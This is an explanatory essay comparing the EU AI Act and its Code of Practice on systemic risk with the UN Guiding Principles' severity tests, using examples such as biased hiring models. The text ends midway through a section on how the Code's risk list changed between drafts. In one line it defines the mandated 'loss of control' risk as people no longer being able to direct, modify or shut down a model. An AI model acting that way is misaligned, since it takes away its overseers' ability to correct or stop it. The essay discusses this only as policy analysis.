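# Using human rights severity tests to decide which AI model risks must be assessed

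## Why the choice of risks to assess is disputed

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for some dangers before release and not others. For example, a model that can write software, answer medical questions and rank job applications might also help a novice make a pathogen, help a thief break into a hospital's network, or mark down applicants with foreign names. Testing properly for any one of these risks takes specialists, time and money. The company therefore has to choose which risks to test for, and the law has to settle how much of that choice to leave to the company.

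The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess "systemic" risks from their models but does not list them. A voluntary code names four that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of human control over the model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must fully assess other risks, such as unfairness to job applicants, only if they judge them to be systemic. Supporters of a short list can argue that catastrophic risks require in-depth testing, while supporters of a longer one can point out that the Act mentions fundamental rights, which have no category of their own among the four. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) suggest another way to choose, which is to rank harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be remedied.

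### Which models fall under the rules

The AI Act mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and places software that sorts CVs for recruiters in the "high-risk" level, one step below the ban. This scheme is hard to apply to a model that has no particular use, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidance covers models that generate language, or turn text into images or video, and whose training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider is the company that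 develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must currently produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that want to build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Only a much smaller group, the providers of models "with systemic risk", must also look for dangers. Systemic risk means risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models as a whole.

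artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what these providers owe. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", along with the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. And they must protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

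That article lists no particular risks, so a provider has only the legal definition to go on. The definition covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole", which excludes very little. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether discrimination against job applicants qualifies. It is plainly a matter of fundamental rights, and a model inside a thousand recruitment tools spreads it widely. But much weaker models discriminate too, so a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. The legislators left the question to codes of practice, which under *Article 56* are to cover the "type and nature" of the systemic risks.

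### What a signature on the Code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter concerns only providers whose models carry systemic risk, and people who argue about "the Code" and its list usually mean this chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter wrote that it "specifies a way of complying" with the Act, so there can be other ways to comply.

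Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves that it has obeyed the law. The European Commission explains in its guidance on signing that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and model access. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

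Adherence to the Code does not give a company immunity, because it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, is more explicit. Its recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and state that these codes grant no presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026). A European harmonised standard would grant one, to the extent that it covers the duties in question. Until such a standard exists, the Commission could in principle accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find it in breach of Article 55.

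The four specified risks are therefore mandatory only for companies that sign the Code. Nobody has to sign, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, but until it does, it must assess all four in full, even if it is confident that its model poses none of them. A company that never signed has no such fixed list, only the general duty in Article 55. It still has to persuade the AI Office that it complies, however, and the Office is likely to compare its measures with the Code, so a gap analysis that omits cyber offence would be hard to defend. The list thus has some influence on companies that rejected it, though how much is untested.

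### Screening, full assessment and mitigation

People arguing about what belongs on the list often confuse three duties that take very different amounts of work. Readers can use artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) to find each duty in the Code.

Screening is a first look at a kind of risk to decide whether it needs further assessment. Under Measure 2.1, the provider compiles an inventory of potential risks from general sources, what it knows about the model (including incident reports), and any guidance from the AI Office and other official bodies. It then considers the characteristics and sources of those risks to identify which are systemic. The provider must identify the four specified risks regardless of that judgement.

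Most of the work is in full assessment. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, reviews the literature and past incidents, and consults experts. It runs evaluations, which can include simulations and experiments on how much more people achieve with the model's help. It then models the risk and estimates, in numbers or in words, how likely and how severe the harm would be. It continues monitoring after release. Commitment 3 covers all of these steps except the scenarios, which come under Commitment 2.

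Under Commitment 4, the provider compares its assessment findings with acceptance criteria that it has set and justified in its own safety framework, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess again. Commitment 5 covers safeguards such as filters, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages.

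In the job applicant example, screening for hiring bias might mean spending a few days reviewing published research and user complaints. Full assessment might mean testing the model in several languages and products on thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then estimating how many people the bias would affect. Mitigation might mean retraining the model or barring its use in recruitment. A campaigner who wants discrimination on the list may be asking for any of these, while a company that objects may have the most expensive one in mind. Providers can also carry out these duties separately. A provider can assess a risk in full, find it acceptable and change nothing, or train a model to refuse racist requests without measuring how it ranks CVs.

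The dispute is over which risks go from screening to full assessment. A provider must fully assess risks in a mandatory category, whatever its own view, but it fully assesses a risk in a discretionary category only if its screening leads it to conclude that the risk qualifies.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UNGPs come from a different tradition, which is concerned with what any company owes the people it affects. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, developed them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains 31 principles under three headings, usually called pillars. States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. All companies, whatever their size, sector or location, have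 a responsibility to respect human rights. People whose rights a company or a state has harmed should have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty and create no new obligations under international law, so a company that ignores them breaks no rule unless a legislature has turned them into one. They are compatible with binding rules, however. The commentary on the first pillar advises states to consider a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, and a statute with a voluntary code attached fits that description. The second pillar may be useful in this dispute because it uses the severity of the harm to people to determine what a company should deal with first.

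### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

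That leniency has ended, and the AI Office can now enforce the rules. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) lists its powers: it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and refusing a request for information can itself be fined.

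The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, writing as a representative of providers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A provider that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

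In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The questions in these public accounts are about how well companies handle risks, mostly ones close to the Code's list. None of the accounts mentions a challenge to a provider over a kind of risk it had screened out.

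The Commission's own summary of the duties does not quite match the Code's list, either. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that, just before enforcement, the Commission named four dangers that makers of the most advanced models must deal with: cyber risks, manipulation, models slipping out of human control, and "threats to fundamental rights". The first three correspond to specified risks in the Code, but the fourth does not, and CBRN is missing from the summary. A news agency's paraphrase is weak evidence, but it fits the statute, whose definition includes fundamental rights.

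The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 at the launch. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the best-known Western developers have therefore accepted the four mandatory categories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy Article 55 by other means for any model that carries systemic risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

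### What a place on the list brings with it

Few people can test frontier models, and they work on the risks that providers are obliged to assess. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, criticises the most demanding duties for relying on providers' self-declarations and calls for more capacity to check them. An office of that size cannot repeat every test, and where providers need not assess a category of risk, it may have no test to check.

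The choice of risks also affects outside testing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including some with few safeguards, unless equally safe models are available. Signatories must also not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. This access is meant to help monitor systemic risks, so a research group that wants to study bias in hiring has a much weaker claim to it if the provider has decided that bias is not a systemic risk.

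CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what the rest of the world will expect of frontier developers. If so, a risk left off the European list could also go without systematic testing elsewhere.

The choice of risks also affects companies that build on a model. Under Article 53, the provider must give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, and the Code's transparency chapter normally allows 14 days to answer a request. If the provider had not tested how the model treats foreign names, a firm that makes recruitment software would learn little about this from the provider and would have to run the tests itself, from outside, on a model it did not train. The Act also has rules for recruitment software, and the Digital Omnibus moved the main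 requirements to 2 December 2027. From the same date, certain organisations that use high-risk systems, such as public employment offices, will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them.

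## Scale, scope and irremediability in the UN Guiding Principles

The UNGPs use the word "severe" in several places but define it only once. According to the commentary to Principle 14, the "severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character". The commentary does not explain these three terms. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide that the UN human rights office developed with Ruggie, explained them a year later. The office stressed that the guide adds nothing to the Principles and does not replace the official commentary, so it is best read as good evidence of what the drafters meant.

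### What each test measures

The tests apply only to impacts on human rights. The guide defines such an impact as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. The relevant rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the core labour conventions, and range from life and freedom from torture to privacy, education and fair working conditions. The tests do not cover a nuisance that affects none of these rights, even if it bothers many people.

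Scale is the gravity of the harm to those who suffer it. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect. The guide mentions the delayed effects of environmental damage, so people who will fall ill in ten years from water polluted today already count toward scope. Irremediability means any limits on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. It is a matter of degree, and compensation reduces it only to the extent that money can achieve that restoration.

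The word "scale" causes a lot of confusion because in the UNGPs it means the gravity of a harm, whereas in everyday English a large-scale harm is one that affects many people. The UNGPs call the number of people affected "scope". A reader who gives "scale" its everyday meaning will therefore count the victims twice and leave out gravity. The UN texts add to the confusion by also using the word in other senses. Principle 14 refers to the "scale and complexity" of a company's procedures, a few lines above the commentary in which scale means gravity, and the United Nations guide elsewhere describes violations "taking place on a large scale" in the ordinary sense.

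A related mistake is to use "severity" to mean gravity alone. In the UNGPs, gravity is one of the three components of severity, so a harm can be severe even if it affects only a few people, or even if the company could eventually remedy it.

The definitions also don't specify who judges severity. In its toolbox for impact assessments, the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2020) advises assessors to consider severity from the perspective of those experiencing the harm. The UN office likewise recommends that companies check their understanding of the potential impact by talking, where possible, to the people at risk. For example, a construction firm that moves a cemetery may record a modest cost and a completed reburial, while the families may regard the move as an irreversible desecration.

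### How the three tests combine

The Principles contain no weights or formula for judging severity, but under the guide an impact needs only one of the three characteristics "to be reasonably considered 'severe'". The office adds that graver or more widespread harms also tend to be harder to remedy.

This rule helps a company decide whether a harm is severe, but not which of two severe harms is worse. One harm ranks above another if it is at least as bad on all three tests (how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to repair) and worse on at least one. If each harm is worse on a different test, the text gives no way to weigh the tests against each other, so the company has to use its judgement.

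The UN human rights office's guide says that companies should always give priority to the risk of involvement in gross human rights abuses. Under Principle 23, they should treat that risk as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. International law has no uniform definition of such abuses, but the guide's list includes genocide, slavery, summary executions, torture, enforced disappearances, prolonged arbitrary detention and systematic discrimination. *Part 17 (Part IV, Chapter 16)* (Backer, 2026), a draft legal commentary on the Principles, finds it unclear whether these terms carry their meaning in international law, their meaning in national law or a looser one. If "systematic discrimination" covers any biased procedure that a company applies to everyone, for example, many ordinary hiring practices would become top priorities.

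### Absolute and relative severity

The UNGPs use severity for several purposes. One, under Principles 14 and 17, is to help determine how elaborate a company's human rights due diligence must be. Due diligence here means the continuing process by which the company finds, acts on, tracks and reports its human rights harms and risks. The company's size also matters, but less than severity. The United Nations guide gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict area. Its procedures must match the very high risk, even though a firm of that size would normally need few.

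Principle 19 concerns harms that a company did not cause but is linked to, for instance through a supplier. If the company cannot persuade the supplier to stop, it should consider ending the relationship. Where the supplier is crucial to its business, the commentary states that the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. Under Principle 21, companies whose operations carry risks of severe harm should also report formally on how they deal with them.

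Under all of these provisions, a company can judge whether a harm is severe without looking at its other harms. Principle 24, which sets the order in which a company acts on its harms, requires a comparison. According to its commentary, severity here is "not an absolute concept", because the company judges each harm against the others it has "identified". If the worst thing a bookshop does is leave some overtime unpaid, that harm comes first. At a mining company where tunnels collapse on workers, the same unpaid overtime comes far down the order. A harm's rank therefore depends on the company's other harms, which makes it awkward to write one list for a whole industry.

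The word "identified" also matters because a company can rank only the harms it has found. A company that searches badly will produce a short and misleadingly tidy ranking.

### What Principle 24 permits

Under Principle 24, a company that needs to prioritise its actions should begin with the impacts that are most severe, or that a delayed response would make irremediable. Backer interprets the need to prioritise strictly, so that a company may address impacts in sequence only when it has no other way of dealing with them. The UN office is slightly less strict and accepts that a company with many partners and complex supply chains may face legitimate resource and logistical limits.

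Neither reading lets the company ignore any impact. Once it has dealt with the most severe impacts, it should turn to the next most severe, and so on until it has addressed them all. It also can't make up for a neglected harm by doing good elsewhere, since, according to the guide, human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset. There is a practical reason to address lesser harms too, because a harm that looks minor at first may grow into a serious abuse if nobody attends to it.

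As Backer points out, Principle 24 lets companies prioritise only "actions to address" impacts. By that stage, a company should already have identified and assessed those impacts under Principle 18, using all internationally recognised human rights as its reference point. Citing Principle 24 to justify leaving a kind of risk unassessed therefore stretches its meaning.

The United Nations commentary to Principle 17 is a better authority, because it allows companies to prioritise the assessment work itself. If a company has so many suppliers or clients that examining them all would be unreasonably difficult, it should identify the general areas where the risk to human rights is "most significant" and start its due diligence there. The Institute for Human Rights and Business gives similar advice in *Practical and Principled Prioritization of Supply Chain Human Rights Risks*. This is much closer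 to the problem an AI provider faces when choosing which risks to take from screening to full assessment. But the drafters had long supply chains in mind, and they did not explicitly tie "significant" to the three tests. Applying severity at this earlier stage is therefore a reasonable extension of the Principles.

The commentary to Principle 24 also qualifies the severity order, which applies "in the absence of specific legal guidance", so a legislature can set a different order. If EU law required companies to address CBRN risks first, a company that complied would be acting consistently with Principle 24, whatever its own ranking had shown. It would still be responsible for addressing the impacts that the law ranked lower or left out, because under Principle 11 the responsibility to respect human rights exists over and above compliance with national law.

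Governments have offered little guidance on how companies should set priorities. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, an archived survey, covers 19 countries' national action plans for carrying out the UNGPs. Only Norway's plan addresses the subject, and its main advice is that a company should explain its reasons.

### Salience and materiality

When a company calls a human rights problem important, it may mean that the problem is bad for people or bad for the company. The business and human rights field has a separate word for each meaning, and uses "salient" for the first. A salient human rights issue is a risk that stands out because it is among the most severe connected with the company's activities. Which issues are salient depends on the sector and the place. A clothing brand will worry about conditions in distant factories, and a mining company about the communities it has to relocate.

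The term "materiality" comes from corporate reporting. The UNGP Reporting Framework, which helps companies report on their human rights performance, defines it as a threshold for deciding what information to disclose, and warns that definitions of that threshold vary considerably. In financial reporting, the usual threshold is whether the information matters to investors, so a material risk is in effect a risk to the business.

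The severity of a company's impact on people can be unrelated to its financial effect on the company. If pesticide from a plantation drifts over a camp of undocumented fruit pickers and makes them ill, their illness is a salient issue. But the plantation's accounts may never reflect it, because the pickers have no lawyer and no access to the press. By contrast, an airline that offends a film star may lose millions in bookings without seriously affecting anyone's rights.

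Fasterling (2016), in *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management*, argues that human rights risk and "social risk" differ in more than the choice of threshold. Social risk is the leverage that people who think badly of a company have over its value. In his view, managing one is conceptually incompatible with managing the other because the two processes differ at every step, from identifying risks to measuring and reducing them. He cites a mining company that brought in consultants, development agencies and socially responsible investors, which may have reduced the pressure on the company while helping harmful practices to continue.

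The UNGPs' drafters were more optimistic. The commentary to Principle 17 allows companies to include human rights in their ordinary risk management, provided that they consider risks to rights-holders as well as material risks to the company. Fasterling acknowledges that his argument is conceptual, and it does not show that every company fails at this. But it does suggest keeping the two rankings separate as a safeguard, because a single combined score would probably hide the risks to the pickers on the plantation.

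EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, also uses "materiality" for harm to people. Under its *ESRS Implementation Guidance IG1* (2023), a company assesses the materiality of its impacts by their severity and likelihood, and bases severity on scale, scope and irremediable character. In a European report, "material" may therefore mean something very close to "severe" in the UNGPs.

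### Four cases

A water company learns that a faulty valve will kill one maintenance worker and that a planned repair will leave a million people without water for an hour. The death is as grave as a harm can be and irreversible, but it directly affects only one person. The interruption affects a million people, but most of them will barely notice it, and the harm ends when the water comes back.

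Most people would deal with the valve first, and so would the UN office, which cites impacts on the right to life as an example of self-evident severity. The rule that produces this answer is less clear. Meeting one test can be enough, so scope alone could make the interruption severe as well. A cost-benefit analyst might then decide that an hour without water is a hundred-thousandth as bad as a death, multiply by a million, and conclude that the interruption is as bad as ten deaths. The Principles don't explicitly forbid this calculation, but the commentary to Principle 18 describes the purpose of assessment as understanding "specific impacts on specific people", which is hard to reconcile with adding up small inconveniences into one large total.

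Now suppose the million people lose their water for a month. Children and hospital patients would be in danger, and the harm would grow more serious the longer it lasted. At some point the repair should come first, but nothing in the text shows where that point is.

Suppose a factory has underpaid 500 workers by a month's wages, and another worker has lost a hand in a machine without a guard. The factory can pay the wages with interest and leave the 500 more or less where they would have been. It can also compensate the injured worker, perhaps with far more than all the wages together, but it can't restore the hand. Under the guide's definition, the size of the payment is irrelevant if it doesn't restore what the person lost. The underpayment is worse in scope, while the injury is worse in scale and irremediability. A company that measured harm by its expected compensation bill could easily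 rank the two in the wrong order.

Whether harm is irremediable is less obvious when the loss is cultural. Backer describes legal scholar Salvador Herencia-Carrasco's analysis of *Sarayaku v. Ecuador*, a case about a Kichwa Indigenous people's land. Nobody had properly consulted the Kichwa, and the resulting priorities did not reflect how irremediable the damage was from their perspective. An outsider might have thought money or replanting would be enough. This is a good reason not to let the company decide alone whether a remedy restores what was lost.

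Delay can make the harm from the same wrong less remediable. The guide's example is unfair dismissal. In the first weeks, the employer can give the workers their jobs back. After a long delay, the workers may have had to move away to find other work, which makes reinstatement much more difficult.

The drafters broadened this part of the commentary in 2011. According to Backer, the 2010 draft gave priority to cases where "the risk of irremediable impact is high". The final version says that a delayed response "may affect remediability", so a company should also take account of delay that would make a remedy worse but not impossible. These priorities go out of date. If a company ranks its harms in January and works through the list until December, the eighth harm may be easy to fix in February but impossible to fix by June.

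Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe impacts "or" those that delay would make irremediable, without ranking the two. Suppose the same employer evicted a village years ago and still owes the families new houses. That harm is graver than the dismissals, but another month's delay will change it less. The sensible course may be to reinstate the workers this week, because it is quick, and then turn to the houses. However, that reasoning relies on the cost and speed of the remedy, which are not among the three tests.

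A harm can be severe under the UN Guiding Principles even if it affects very few people. For example, a food manufacturer might switch to an ingredient that is fatal to people with a rare inherited disorder, of whom there are perhaps twelve in the country. Ranking risks by the number of people affected would put this one near the bottom. Under the Guiding Principles, it is severe on scale alone, because scale means the gravity of the harm, and it also meets the irremediability test because death cannot be remedied.

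The case is harder when the competing harm is also grave. If another ingredient would kill two hundred people without the disorder, the two harms are equal in scale and irremediability, but the harm to the twelve ranks second because it affects fewer people. The United Nations guide asks companies to consider the vulnerability of groups such as children, Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities, and the risk that delay will hurt them disproportionately. Vulnerability mostly counts through the three existing tests rather than as a fourth test, since the same act may be graver for a marginalised person or harder to put right. This makes little difference for the twelve, because death is no worse for them than for the two hundred. They must rely on the rule that lower-ranked harms still have to be addressed in turn.

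### Does ranking harms rank rights?

The main theoretical objection to ranking impacts by severity is that human rights are not supposed to be ranked. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, 171 states reaffirmed their commitment to the Universal Declaration, and the UN's standard position is that human rights are indivisible, interdependent and interrelated. Backer quotes a 2023 article by Essink, Quintavalla and Temperman for the strict version of this doctrine, in which indivisibility means that "a prioritization is not possible". Every impact in the UNGPs is an impact on some right, so companies that consistently put deaths ahead of, say, restrictions on trade unions appear to be putting the right to life ahead of freedom of association, even if they don't describe it that way.

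The guide states that there is "no hierarchy in international human rights law" in the same passage that tells companies to begin with the greatest harm. These are consistent because companies rank impacts while treating the rights themselves as equal. For example, a clinic that posts one appointment letter to the wrong address infringes a patient's privacy slightly. A telecoms company that gives a dissident's messages to the secret police infringes the same right, and the dissident may be tortured as a result. The first impact ranks near the bottom of a company's list and the second at the top, so the right to privacy has no fixed rank. The clinic must still deal with the misdirected letter eventually, which it would not have to do if the patient's right were overridden.

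I think this reply is logically sound, because ranking events does not entail ranking the rights they affect. It works less well in practice. Loss of life is always grave and irreversible, so impacts on the right to life will rank at the top, while many impacts on rights such as leisure or participation in cultural life will rank low. Someone who looked only at what companies did first would probably infer a hierarchy of rights, even though nobody has declared one. The list of gross abuses strengthens that impression because it gives automatic priority to certain kinds of violation.

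Ranking harms by severity is also difficult because rights depend on each other. A factory's ban on its union could lead to deaths later if the union was the only body able to complain about locked fire exits. A company that looks only at the immediate harm will rank the ban too low, because it may seem less harmful than locking the exits. How often rights depend on each other in this way is disputed, and Backer points to an exchange on the subject between the philosophers James Nickel and Pablo Gilabert. Companies can partly address the difficulty by including foreseeable consequences when they judge scale and scope, although that makes the ranking more speculative.

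The reply depends mostly on the company eventually reaching every harm. The order affects only when each person gets attention if the company works all the way down from the gravest harm to the slightest. But if its money runs out halfway, or new severe harms keep arriving, the people with the least severe harms get nothing, and for them the order might as well be a hierarchy of rights. The same would be true of an AI provider that tested its models for the most severe risks before every release and never had time for the rest.

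## Systemic risk in the AI Act and its Code of Practice

A company that follows the UNGPs starts with how badly a harm affects people. Under the AI Act, a provider must first ask whether a risk is "systemic", which depends partly on the capabilities the risk comes from. A harm can therefore be severe on all three UN tests and still fall outside the duty to assess. Much of the dispute over the Code's list is about the wording of the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints this definition at the start of the appendix that contains the list.

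### The definition clause by clause

The Act defines systemic risk as a type of "risk", which Article 3(2) defines by the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act does not divide severity into scale, scope and irremediability, so "severity" has a looser meaning in the Act than in the UNGPs.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Suppose only the best model can plan a break-in to a bank's network, and two years later dozens of cheap models can do it too. The danger to the bank has grown, but a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, and so no longer systemic.

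The Act does not define "specific". On a strict reading, the clause excludes any risk that a weaker model also poses. On a looser reading, a risk can also be specific to something that causes it or makes it much worse. For example, a weak model can write a passable fraudulent email, but a strong one might hold ten thousand convincing conversations at once, each tailored to its victim. The looser reading would include this new kind of fraud, which the strict reading would exclude along with all other fraud.

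The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to any of five interests, one of which is fundamental rights. The definition mentions fundamental rights nowhere else. The word "actual" covers harms that are already happening, so a provider can't dismiss discrimination merely because it is familiar. Read literally, the clause treats harm to people's rights as one way of affecting a market, which is a poor description of harms such as wrongful arrest. The Code avoids this problem by making the five interests types of risk in their own right.

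Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products. "Scale" here has its everyday meaning of size. A flaw in a model used in thousands of products will usually meet this condition.

A risk must meet all of these conditions. An effect on fundamental rights helps show that a risk has a significant impact, but not that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the main point of disagreement between the two sides.

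### Recital 110 and Annex XIII

Recital 110 of the Act, which explains the law but imposes no duties, illustrates systemic risk with examples ranging from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to disinformation. The European arm of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, emphasises in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the examples include harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. It adds that, under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

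*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) explains that the legislators deliberately took almost all of the recital from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a G7 text that asks developers of advanced AI to deal with bias and privacy. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer, so this is first-hand testimony, although from a critic of the Code. It supports the view that the legislators meant to follow an international consensus that includes harms from bias and to privacy. But this borrowing also makes the recital a weaker guide to Article 3(65). The G7 did not choose its examples to illustrate the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so the list can't prove that every item on it meets that condition.

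Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding which models carry the duties, including the numbers of business users and end users. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek says R1 took too little computation to reach the threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it.

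If the Commission designated a model because millions of people used it, the reason for concern would be the model's reach. On a strict reading of Article 3(65), only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities count as systemic, so it would be hard to say what the model's provider was supposed to assess.

### How a risk comes to be assessed under the Code

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to fully assess the four specified risks. To identify others, signatories start with the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They "will draw upon" a set of examples when they compile their own list of candidates for full assessment. These examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse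 material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories must therefore at least consider the main rights-related harms.

The signatory then analyses each candidate. Appendix 1.2 contains three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six "contributing" characteristics follow:

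- The risk increases with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The point about reversal resembles irremediability in the UNGPs, and the next section compares the two sets of criteria. The appendix does not weight the contributing characteristics or specify how many a risk should have. The word "essential" suggests that a risk must have all three characteristics under that heading, but the appendix describes both groups only as considerations that "inform" the decision.

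Appendix 1.3 covers the sources of risk. It lists 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 other factors, such as the model's access to tools, how many people use it and how easily someone could steal it. The capabilities include any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the propensities include discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights.

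The model that marks down job applicants with foreign names poses a risk of discrimination, which is among the examples, so the risk belongs on the signatory's list of candidates. The risk increases with reach, spreading at scale if many recruitment products use the model, and the impact could well be significant. It may also be hard to reverse, since applicants who never learn why they were rejected can't ask for a review. But if the signatory decides that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it doesn't have to carry out the full assessment. For cyber offence, it would have to do so even if it reached the same conclusion.

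Appendix 1.4 describes the four specified risks in some detail. CBRN covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model makes it much easier for malicious people to get started. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. According to its description, this could undermine fundamental rights, including through "exploitation based on protected characteristics". The mandatory categories would therefore include a campaign of tailored messages to frighten an ethnic minority away from the polls, but not a recruitment tool that rejects members of that minority.

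The Code of Practice states that its four risks follow from the types, characteristics and sources of risk in the rest of the appendix, together with international approaches. It doesn't explain how, so readers can't tell why manipulation is one of the four and discrimination isn't.

### The list from draft to draft

Discrimination was on the list until March 2025. The table follows it, along with privacy and sexual abuse imagery, through the four published versions.

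| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal | Among "other" risks | Example to consider in screening |
| Privacy | Example of a further risk that signatories may identify | Additional risk that signatories must consider | Among "other" risks | Example to consider in screening |
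| Sexual abuse imagery | Open question | Additional risk that signatories must consider | Among "other" risks | Example to consider in screening |

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: early versions of today's four, the use of models to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters had not yet settled the criteria for this list. They asked readers, among other things, which considerations should decide whether a risk is systemic, which further risks deserved priority, and how to treat AI-generated abuse imagery.

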